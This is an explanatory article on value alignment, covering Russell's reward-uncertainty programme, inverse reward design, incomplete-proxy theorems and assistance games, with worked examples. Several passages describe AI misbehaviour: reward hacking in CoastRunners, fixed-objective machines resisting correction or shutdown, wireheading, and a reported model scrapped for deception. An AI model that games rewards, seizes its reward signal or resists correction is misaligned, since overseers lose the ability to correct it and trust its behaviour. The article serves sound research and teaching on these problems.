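# Value alignment and reward uncertainty: should AI systems be built not to know what humans want?

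## What value alignment asks, and the ideas the debate uses

Value alignment is the problem of making AI systems serve the values of the people they affect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the DeepMind researcher Iason Gabriel (2020) divides it into a technical question, how to encode values so that a machine reliably acts on them, and a normative question, which values to encode. He doubts that engineers can answer the technical question first and then add whatever values they like. The main method he considers, reinforcement learning, trains a system to maximise its total numerical reward over time, which suits a moral theory like utilitarianism much better than one built on rights.

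The usual small example is a boat-racing computer game called CoastRunners. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that had learned to maximise its score in the game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but it went in circles, running up a high score without ever reaching the end. The agent had learned well, but the fault was in the score, which was a proxy reward, a number that stood in for what the designers wanted but did not match it.

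The worry is that the same gap could appear in a system that runs something people depend on, where it would matter more than it does for a boat in a game. One response is to write better scores. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) instead propose that designers stop giving the machine a finished objective and have it treat the human objective as unknown.

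### From Turing and Wiener to Russell

In 1951 Alan Turing told BBC radio listeners that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. He said humanity ought to feel greatly humbled even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing mentioned the off-switch only in passing and did not ask whether it would work. In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell quotes the passage and later mocks the idea that people can just switch off a superintelligent machine, since such a machine would anticipate that.

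Turing also said in 1951 that machines would before long "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) believes that Turing had in mind machines pursuing fixed objectives at odds with human benefit. This reading is generous, because Turing does not mention the machines' objectives in the passage Russell quotes.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the point about objectives clearly in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He had been studying checkers programs that adjusted their strategy based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that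 production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns war from a war game and wins on points by sacrificing the nation's survival.

Wiener concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Russell and Gabriel both quote this sentence without its condition that the machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before it finishes. People could therefore meet Wiener's concern either by getting the purpose right or by keeping the ability to intervene in time. Much of the present dispute is over which of these to rely on, and whether the ability to intervene can itself rest on the machine having roughly the right purpose.

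The name came much later, when Russell (2014) wrote of "the value alignment problem" in *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to the website Edge.org. He called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" and explained why small omissions matter. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables, such as unsold stock in the bottle factory, which the objective left out.

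The forum post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* traces the shorter phrase "AI alignment" to this essay. The phrase spread through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in the field. In another forum discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined?*, a MIRI staff member recalls that Russell suggested the term to the institute in 2014, and that MIRI deliberately dropped the word "value" so that people would not equate learning human values with the whole problem. People still disagree about whether the two are the same.

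### Agents, rewards and policies

Russell defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, which covers people, robots, corporations and thermostats. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do, given what it has perceived. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers meaning better. (Economists speak of utility, which means the same thing here.) In reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward function and the system finds, by trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as it can. Russell uses "the standard model" for the general arrangement in which people fix the objective and the machine optimises it. He notes that it extends well beyond AI, since control theorists minimise cost functions and statisticians minimise loss functions.

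The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

Take a kitchen robot that has to serve a hot drink. The water is either cold or hot, and the robot can heat it or pour it. Heating works nine times in ten. Pouring hot water earns a reward of 10, pouring cold water earns 2, and either one ends the task. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Pouring straight away from cold is therefore worth 2. Heating first is worth V, where

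V = 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × V),

because the robot waits one step and then has hot water with probability 0.9, or is back where it started with probability 0.1. This gives V ≈ 8.9, so the best policy is to heat until the water is hot and then pour. The answer depends entirely on the 10 and the 2, which somebody had to choose. If the owner wanted a cold drink, the robot would carry out the wrong policy flawlessly.

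In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the whole state. For example, the robot might have no thermometer and hear only the kettle's click, which sometimes comes too early. It has to act on its belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, and revise that belief with each observation. An action can be worth taking purely for the information it brings, such as touching the kettle before pouring. Russell's programme treats the owner's reward function as the hidden part of the state.

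### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

If the reward is hidden, the robot has to learn about it, and the obvious evidence is what the owner does. Looking for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Andrew Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000 as extracting a reward function from observed *optimal* behaviour.

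People do not behave optimally, though. They slip, get distracted and reach for the wrong tin. The most common repair is to model them as noisily rational (also called Boltzmann rational), which means that they choose better options more often, but not always. In symbols, the probability that a person chooses option *a* is proportional to exp(β × U(a)), where U(a) is the utility of *a* to that person. Dividing by the total over all the options makes the probabilities add up to one:

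P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b)), with the sum running over every available option b.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random at β = 0 and come closer to always being the best ones as β grows. Errors also become rarer as the difference in utility between the options grows. With two options and β = 1, a person picks the worse one about 47 times in 100 when the utilities differ by 0.1, and fewer than once in 100 when they differ by 5.

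Suppose the kitchen robot does not know whether its owner prefers coffee or tea, and its prior belief, held before it sees any choices, is 50 per cent for each. Suppose also that the preferred drink has utility 1 for the owner, the other has utility 0, and β = 1. A coffee-lover then chooses coffee with probability 0.73, and a tea-lover chooses it with probability 0.27. Using Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its prior for each hypothesis by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives its posterior belief. After one cup of coffee, the posterior for "prefers coffee" is 73 per cent. After three cups in a row, it is 95 per cent. If the third cup is tea instead, the posterior falls back to 73 per cent, because the tea cancels one of the coffees.

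How much the robot learns from each cup depends on β. If β is zero, it learns nothing from any number of cups. If β is very high, it becomes almost certain of the owner's preference after one cup, even if the owner reached for the wrong tin that morning. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone, however many the robot observes, can't distinguish a person who cares little from one who chooses carelessly.

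In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a system to score well on a model of human ratings. Much of RLHF is based on the same formula, applied to pairs of answers.

### What the reward function is supposed to stand for

So far we have relied heavily on the phrase "what people want" without defining it. Gabriel distinguishes six things we might align a machine with, and finds problems with each.

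| Target | What the agent does | Trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Excessive literalism: King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got it |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful, and a very fast system may have to act without any |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Many reward functions fit the same behaviour; people choose things that harm them, want to control or hurt others, and learn to want less when they have had little |
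| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Someone has to correct the preferences they actually observe, and a rational, well-informed person can still have cruel ends |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Stealing may be in someone's interest; there is no rule here for trading one person's interests against another's |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by the lights of an individual or a society | Which values, and who gets to select them? |

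Gabriel favours the last row, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse as fair. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that he defines values too vaguely to put into practice. It offers a narrower definition that researchers can at least ask people about: values are the criteria a person uses to make choices, excluding those that are merely means to something else.

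In IRL the reward function usually stands for preferences. Gabriel classes the inference of rewards from behaviour as a revealed-preference approach, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) likewise counts Russell among those who want to align machines with human preferences, possibly through IRL. Gabriel's label fits the evidence IRL uses, which is behaviour, but slightly misdescribes what IRL tries to infer. On a strict revealed-preference view, whatever the owner chose is what the owner preferred. The noisily rational model allows for mistakes, so the robot could watch its owner drink tea and still think that coffee was the favourite. It tries to recover the preference behind the behaviour, which lies somewhere between Gabriel's revealed and informed preferences.

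How close it gets to informed preferences depends on how good the model of human error is. The β formula covers random mistakes, but not addiction, ignorance or lowered hopes, which lead people to make the same bad choice repeatedly and are the cases that bother Gabriel most. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, since a person's click on a link may neither benefit them nor reflect their values.

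Russell does not mean a moral code when he speaks of human values. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replies to a critic that nobody he knows in the field expects to give machines a single universal set of values.

### Russell's regret, and four views

In October 2026 Russell said he was sorry to have introduced the term. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell commented, "I think it's about time," in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), gives his reasons for the regret. He said people have come to think that the only solution is a perfectly aligned machine, which knows exactly what humans want and helps them get it, and he considers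 that unattainable. He also objected to treating alignment as a one-time job, after which people can leave the system to run by itself.

This is mostly consistent with his programme, which since its early days has tried to do without a machine that knows exactly what people want. He objects to the word because it has come to mean the opposite of what he proposes.

Russell and his colleagues at CHAI hold that a machine should aim only at what people want, start out uncertain what that is, and learn it mainly from their behaviour. They formalise this as an assistance game, in which human and machine share a reward that only the human knows. Researchers who put corrigibility first (a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting) reply that shutdown has to work even when the machine has learned the wrong values, and so must not depend on them. *Beyond Preferences in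 AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them out of values, norms and reasons, and that preferences are useful only as evidence of these. Some researchers doubt that training makes a chosen reward the machine's goal, since a system can learn to score well on a reward without adopting it as a goal.

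## The case for leaving the human reward unknown to the machine

Russell usually begins with King Midas, who forgot to exclude his food and his family from his golden touch, and starved. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) uses "King Midas problem" for any case where a person's stated objective differs from what they want.

People often state objectives badly and avoid disaster by correcting themselves when they see the result. In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell, following Wiener, argues that badly defined purposes were a minor risk while machines were stupid, because people could reset the machine and try again. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Russell co-supervised, gives two reasons to expect more harm as systems improve. People will deploy better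 systems where more is at stake, and those systems will be more effective at exploiting gaps between the stated and intended objectives. In addition, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as Russell puts it, a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist correction.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares reward functions with contracts. Economists take it for granted that two parties can't usually write a contract that covers every event. Foreseeing everything is costly or impossible, and sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that, for similar reasons, designers can't specify a reward perfectly and should plan for it to always be incomplete.

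Russell's favourite real example is social media feeds that maximise clicks. In Science Focus he states, without citing a measurement, that they have moved the political views of hundreds of millions of people towards extremes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he writes only that they may be contributing to polarisation. The argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because a theorem also supports it.

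### What an incomplete objective does to the things it omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person whose utility rises with each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses some of them up. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The person gives a robot a proxy reward that covers only J < L of the attributes, and the robot pushes the proxy towards the highest value it can reach.

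Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the resource limit caps the sum of their squares at 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy because these are easier to measure.

Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the first two, total utility at first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes stand at 5, so anyone who checked on the system early would have seen it doing well. Utility then falls as the shift continues. The proxy peaks at 14.1, up from 2, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Total utility is then also 14.1, which leaves the users worse off than when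 they started.

The loss in this example is modest, but the theorem covers much worse ones. Under a condition on the shape of the world, for any level of utility, however low, full optimisation of any fixed incomplete proxy will end below that level if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all feasible states that give the person at least the named utility. From there the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little further and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. This raises the score, so the state with the highest score overall must give the person less than the named utility. The result does not depend on the optimisation algorithm.

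The condition on the world is that the states that are both feasible and good enough form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition fails if, for example, a person's utility is x + y for two attributes x and y, and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 10. A robot that cares only about x can then move to x = 1,000 and y = −990, and the person still has a utility of 10. Such a person, unlike Midas, would swap food for gold at the same rate forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if, among other things, the utility a person gets from each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero. That seems true of most things people want.

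The floor condition is easier to doubt, because some losses stop at a tolerable level, as they did in the feed. The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the robot optimises it fully.

Economists have since borrowed part of the model. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) likewise assumes that an AI agent's score on an unauthorised task does not reflect the damage to the business. But its agent also values real profit, so it diverts capacity to the task only until the score gained by diverting a little more no longer outweighs the expected profit lost. An agent that gives some weight to the real objective can therefore stop well short of the extreme in the theorem.

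### A complete list with the wrong weights

The philosopher Neth objected in 2026 that the theorem covers only proxies that leave attributes out. A designer might instead list everything that matters but get the relative weights wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this case and two others in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They assume training guarantees that the machine's value function matches the human one to some degree, and ask whether a catastrophic value function could still meet that guarantee. They call a value function catastrophic only if every way of optimising it drives expected human value to its worst possible level as optimising power grows without limit.

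The argument assumes a world with a finite number of states, none of them perfect in human eyes. Training guarantees that the machine's value function disagrees with the human one on at most a given fraction of states. A catastrophic value function can still meet that guarantee unless the fraction is too small to allow even one disagreement. The example is a railway junction with two switches, and so four settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one where the trains crash, 0. The machine agrees about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, the highest of the four. With ten switches, a single error among 1,024 settings is enough. If people regard some states as perfect, the machine has to be wrong about all of those and one more, so training can allow more disagreement and still rule out catastrophe.

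The result is harsher for a continuous, bounded world. Suppose the human and machine value functions are both continuous and run from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that they rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. However strict that guarantee is, some catastrophic machine value function meets it. One can be built by adding a very thin spike of high machine value at the state people like least. Random checks will almost never land on the spike, but a strong optimiser will find it.

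The last case, from Neth, is a machine whose value function rises with every attribute people care about but may trade them off differently than people would. If the set of feasible states is bounded, the machine will end up on the frontier where gaining more of one attribute means losing some of another. For every point on that frontier, including the one people like least, some function of this kind leads the machine to it or arbitrarily near it. For example, a restaurant agent whose value function rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction could serve as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers. This is better than the Midas outcome because the machine wastes nothing. The very worst outcome is possible only if the feasible set has an unusual shape.

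These proofs show that bad functions exist, not how likely training is to produce one, and Cross and colleagues describe the spiked function as not particularly natural. Still, the results count against the common hope that a value function which is right almost everywhere is almost safe. They apply whether a programmer wrote the function or a machine learned it from people. They would also apply to Russell's machine if it stopped learning and began to optimise its best guess without limit, because that guess would be a proxy too.

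### Russell's three principles

Russell would start by changing how the field defines its goal. In his account, AI researchers began with the sensible idea that people are intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their objectives, and applied it unchanged to machines. He would instead build machines whose actions achieve *our* objectives, and he develops this into three principles in *Human Compatible* (2019).

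1. **"The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences."** The machine then has no purpose of its own and no reason to protect itself except to be of use to people. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, also uses this principle to correct a naive form of inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches its owner every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee. It should not start wanting coffee itself.

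2. **The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.** A machine that is sure of its objective has nothing to learn from a person who objects to what it is doing. If it is unsure, the objection is useful to it. Russell thinks this "in a way" sidesteps Wiener's problem, because nobody has to put exactly the right purpose into the machine. The sidestep is incomplete, since somebody still has to choose which possible preferences the machine considers and how likely each one is at the start.

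3. **The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.** The machine has to know something about what people want, or it would be useless, and the preferences themselves are in people's heads. Russell counts a great deal as behaviour, including commands, requests, permissions, inaction and the objects people make. He does not mean that the machine should copy what it sees. In his TED talk he imagines a passport official who takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling. A machine that understood the official would help with the schooling, and would not take up bribery.

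Russell presents the standard model as a special case of this one. If designers could state the objective completely and correctly, as they can for a chess program whose goal is to win, they could give it to the machine and no uncertainty would remain.

### When uncertainty changes what a machine does

The second principle, that the machine should be uncertain about the reward, is not enough by itself to make the machine act carefully or respond to what people tell it.

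Suppose a machine gives probability p₁ to the reward function R₁, p₂ to R₂, and so on, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The expected reward of action *a* is

R̄(a) = p₁R₁(a) + p₂R₂(a) + …

If the machine can learn nothing more about the reward, it behaves like a standard machine with a fixed objective. It averages over the possible rewards to get R̄, a single number for each action. A machine that was certain the reward was R̄ would make the same choices. The same holds for long plans, because the total reward of a plan is a sum of rewards.

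Suppose the kitchen robot is 60 per cent sure that its owner prefers coffee to tea. The preferred drink is worth 10 and the other is worth nothing, so on average coffee is worth 6 and tea is worth 4. If the robot can't ask, it makes coffee every time. Now suppose it can ask, the owner answers truthfully, and the interruption subtracts 1. Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot asks. A robot with the average as its fixed objective would never ask, because it would value coffee at 6 whatever the owner replied, and the interruption would reduce that to 5.

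If the robot were 95 per cent sure that its owner wanted coffee, making it straight away would be worth 9.5, and the robot would do so without asking first. That is reasonable if the 95 per cent is well founded, but the robot would be just as unwilling to ask if the figure came from a bad model of the owner.

Russell likewise notes in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* that uncertainty about objectives is irrelevant in standard decision problems unless the environment provides further information about them. Elsewhere he says the main difference between his model and the standard one is that information about preferences flows from people to machines at "run-time", while the machine is operating. The second principle therefore has little effect without the third. A machine could be very uncertain about human rewards and still ignore its owner's shouting if its model treated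 shouting as uninformative about them.

Leaving the reward unknown also changes the role of the reward signal. In ordinary reinforcement learning the signal is the reward, so a clever enough system may try to seize control of it, which researchers call wireheading. Russell would treat the signal as a human action that carries information about a reward the machine can't see. A machine that generated the signal itself would learn nothing about what its owner wants, so it would have nothing to gain by doing it.

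### Treating a written reward as evidence

If a button press is evidence about what a person wants, so is a reward function that the person writes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot to travel to a target. She expects the robot to encounter grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The reward works well on her test maps, but the robot later drives into lava, which Alice had never considered.

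Alice's reward said nothing against lava, but she wrote it for maps that contained none. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on those maps, so her choice can't tell the robot which of the two she meant. Inverse reward design makes this into a calculation. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces *in the setting she had in mind* is good by her true reward:

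P(proxy | true reward, training setting) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training).

This is the noisily rational model again, and the choice is now which reward function to write. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

P(true reward | proxy, training setting) ∝ P(proxy | true reward, training setting) × P(true reward).

What the robot can learn from a proxy reward depends on the training setting. Suppose the robot starts with a 10 per cent belief that lava is harmful, and Alice can write either a proxy that ignores lava or one that penalises it. She writes the one that ignores it. If the training maps contain no lava, both proxies produce the same behaviour, so she was equally likely to write either, and the robot's belief stays at 10 per cent.

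The robot would draw a very different conclusion from the same written reward if Alice's test map did have lava on it. Suppose the direct route across the lava is worth 8 if lava is harmless and −2 if it is harmful, and the detour is worth 6 either way. With β = 1, a designer who thought lava harmless would write the first proxy 88 per cent of the time, while one who knew it was harmful would write it about once in 3,000 times. The probability the robot assigns to lava being harmful therefore drops to about 0.004 per cent.

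The robot still has to decide what to do with a 10 per cent belief. Outside, with the same routes and values, the direct route has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and the detour is worth 6. A robot that maximises expected reward drives into the lava. This is the averaging result again, since the robot has no way to learn more before it arrives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see the problem and have the robot plan cautiously instead. It draws a sample of reward functions from its belief and picks the route that does best under the worst of them. The worst case is −2 for the direct route and 6 for the detour, so it goes round. (A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the possible reward functions.)

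The machine's caution comes from a separate decision rule that the designers added. That rule uses the machine's uncertainty to identify where the danger might be, but without the rule, a machine could be equally uncertain and not cautious at all.

The experiments used small grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used inverse reward design with cautious planning entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. They also avoided a form of reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend). When some cells matched the target on one sensor but grass on another, the robots went to a target that matched on both.

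In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The method still worked well when Alice's proxy was a simple function of those measurements. Both kinds of robot did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as target. The robot using inverse reward design faced a harder inference, because the training behaviour it reasoned from now depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the measurements. It had to find a weighted sum that fitted this behaviour and also work out how unsure to be about it.

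The paper acknowledges that caution has drawbacks. The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold. Worst-case planning also needs a zero point, because "worst" depends on what the planner compares each option with. If the designers set the value of one option to zero under every possible reward, the robot will choose that option unless another scores higher under all of them. The researchers tried several reference points, and the typical experience from training worked best, which they suspected was because the test maps resembled the training maps. In effect, this reference point makes the robot prefer what was typical in training. That preference is sensible near lava, but it is the designers' value judgement rather than something the robot inferred.

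The method also assumes that the robot knows a lot about its designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes it knows which proxies she could have chosen and what behaviour each would have produced. The robot's starting beliefs must also include something close to the true reward. If it saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, and considered only rewards that were weighted sums of these, probably none of those rewards would be right, and no amount of inference would help.

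### Is uncertainty necessary, or only one remedy?

The theorem on incomplete proxies is evidence against optimising a fixed proxy without limit. It isn't yet evidence for reward uncertainty, because there are other ways to avoid unlimited optimisation of a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two, and the robot doesn't hold a probability distribution over rewards in either.

One approach requires the robot to leave every attribute omitted from the proxy exactly as it found it. If the proxy values the listed attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain for the person. But the robot has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has written down.

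The other remedy is for a person to keep rewriting the proxy. This guarantees nothing if the robot may wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score, in which case the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. But each short stretch of optimisation helps if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and if the person always includes in the proxy the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Combining the two remedies leads, in theory, to the best possible state.

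Cross and colleagues prefer to limit the optimisation itself, and point to quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of actions instead of taking the best one. If one in a million options is disastrous, a 1 per cent quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disastrous one. This works well against the thin spike, which is dangerous only if the machine looks for the single highest point, but less well for the content feed, where a large share of the high-scoring options probably sacrifice diversity and well-being.

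Better specification also helps. The theorem doesn't apply if the specified reward includes every attribute, and even with the wrong weights, the machine will at least reach the frontier. How reassuring this is depends on how bad the worst point on the frontier is.

In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell claims only that designers *can* approach the problem through uncertainty, and he names minimising impact and updating incentives as theoretical solutions. Russell goes further and calls uncertainty crucial. The arguments so far support Hadfield-Menell's claim better than Russell's.

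The argument for uncertainty is that the other remedies rely on information the machine lacks. The feed's proxy doesn't show where utility stops rising and starts to fall, so either a person has to notice or the machine has to have a reason to ask. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that rewriting the proxy works only if the robot lets people do it. A robot with a fixed proxy may have a reason to resist, since replacing that proxy could lead to a worse result by the original measure. The next step in Russell's case is a proof that a suitably uncertain machine would have no such reason.

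After the TED talk, the host, Chris Anderson, asked why designers couldn't hard-wire a rule that the machine must let any human switch it off. Russell called that a terrible idea and gave the example of a self-driving car that its five-year-old passenger could switch off. This is a good objection to letting anyone press the switch, but it doesn't show that a rule naming the right people would fail.

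## How an assistance game works

Russell's argument that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off is about a particular kind of game between a person and a machine. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game and named it CIRL. Most researchers now call it an assistance game.

The assistance game came from dissatisfaction with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person who acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't teach an onlooker much. A good teacher would explain the steps, point out where the spare coffee is and let the learner try, even if the first cups were bad. The ordinary model leaves out this kind of teaching because it assumes the person simply does the task well.

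### The players and one round of play

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- one set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives a number to each state *s*, human action a_H and robot action a_R, depending on which parameter θ is the true one;
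- a prior P₀, the probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, as in any MDP.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. Only the human sees θ. In each round, both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, the world moves to its next state, and the robot updates its belief about θ.

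In the kitchen, θ could be the owner's preference between coffee and tea. In the first round, the owner reaches for the tea tin while the robot fills the kettle, and the robot assigns a higher probability to her preferring tea. In the second round, the robot takes down the teapot, and if the owner shakes her head, it updates that probability again.

The robot earns rewards but does not observe them. Its policy can depend on the states and actions it has observed but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ.

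Because the reward is shared, the human gains when the robot learns something useful about θ. She therefore has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to watch and ask, although neither was programmed to. An earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the robot's environment, not as a player, so it couldn't represent her reasons for teaching. The game also differs from the usual economic model of an employer and an employee, in which the employee has aims of their own. The players in an assistance game differ only in what they know and what they can do.

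### Turning two players into one

Solving the game means finding a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. This is very hard for cooperative games in general. If each player has seen things the other hasn't, each has to reason about what the other may have seen, and the known general methods take time that grows doubly exponentially.

An assistance game is easier to solve because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees everything visible to both players, but not θ. Each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule for choosing hers, such as "if you prefer coffee, reach for the coffee tin; if you prefer tea, reach for the tea tin". The human applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator updates a belief about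 θ based on what she does.

The hidden state of this POMDP is the state of the world plus θ, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θs. The robot can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its current belief about θ, without storing the history of play.

This takes exponentially less computation than the general case, but still a lot. A POMDP planner has to find a good action for every belief it might come to hold, and there is a continuum of possible beliefs. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator also has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 instruction sheets to choose from.

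The reduction also assumes that a coordinator can program both players to follow an agreed plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly infeasible, though they think the solutions might help train people to be better teachers. Later researchers have mostly assumed a fixed model of how the human behaves and looked for the robot's best response to it. This turns the problem into a POMDP for the robot alone, but the quality of the solution depends on how accurate that model is.

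### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example about office supplies to show why a person should teach the robot. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

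The robot gets no more evidence once it starts work, so by the averaging result from the previous section, it should act as if θ were equal to the mean of its beliefs about θ. An even split is worth 50 whatever θ is. Making 90 paperclips is worth 90θ, which is more than 50 only if θ is above 5/9. By symmetry, making 90 staples is worth more than 50 only if θ is below 4/9.

Now suppose the human acts as if she were alone. Two paperclips are worth 2θ to her, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is worth 1. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If a robot that expects this sees her make two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples.

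That is a poor result for someone with θ = 0.49, who hardly cares which kind of item she gets and so would rather have 100 items than 90. She can do better by considering how the robot will respond before she moves.

| Human makes | Robot replies with | Total value | Value if θ = 0.49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |

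Making one of each gives her 0.02 less on her own move than two staples, which would have been worth 1.02, but 4.1 more on the robot's. It is her best first move whenever 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which means θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot has no reason to change its replies once it understands what she is doing. It now takes one of each to mean that θ is near the middle, and its best reply is still 50 of each.

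Averaged over all values of θ, a human who acts as if alone gets 69 and one who signals gets about 69.27. This gain is tiny, but it is nearly all that was available, since even a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the average only to 69.28. The example shows, as a point of principle, that an expert demonstration, which ordinary IRL assumes the human will give, is not always the best one. Designers who build learners on that assumption should expect experienced users to depart from it.

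### Teaching, and noticing that one is being taught

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching on a grid map where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the game, and the robot, which ran a standard IRL algorithm, acted alone from a random position in the second half. When the human acted as an expert, it drove straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location, whereas a human acting as a teacher visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robots with teachers lost less reward than those with experts, whether the reward depended on three features of the map or ten.

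Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be moderately reliable. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions with the same best route.

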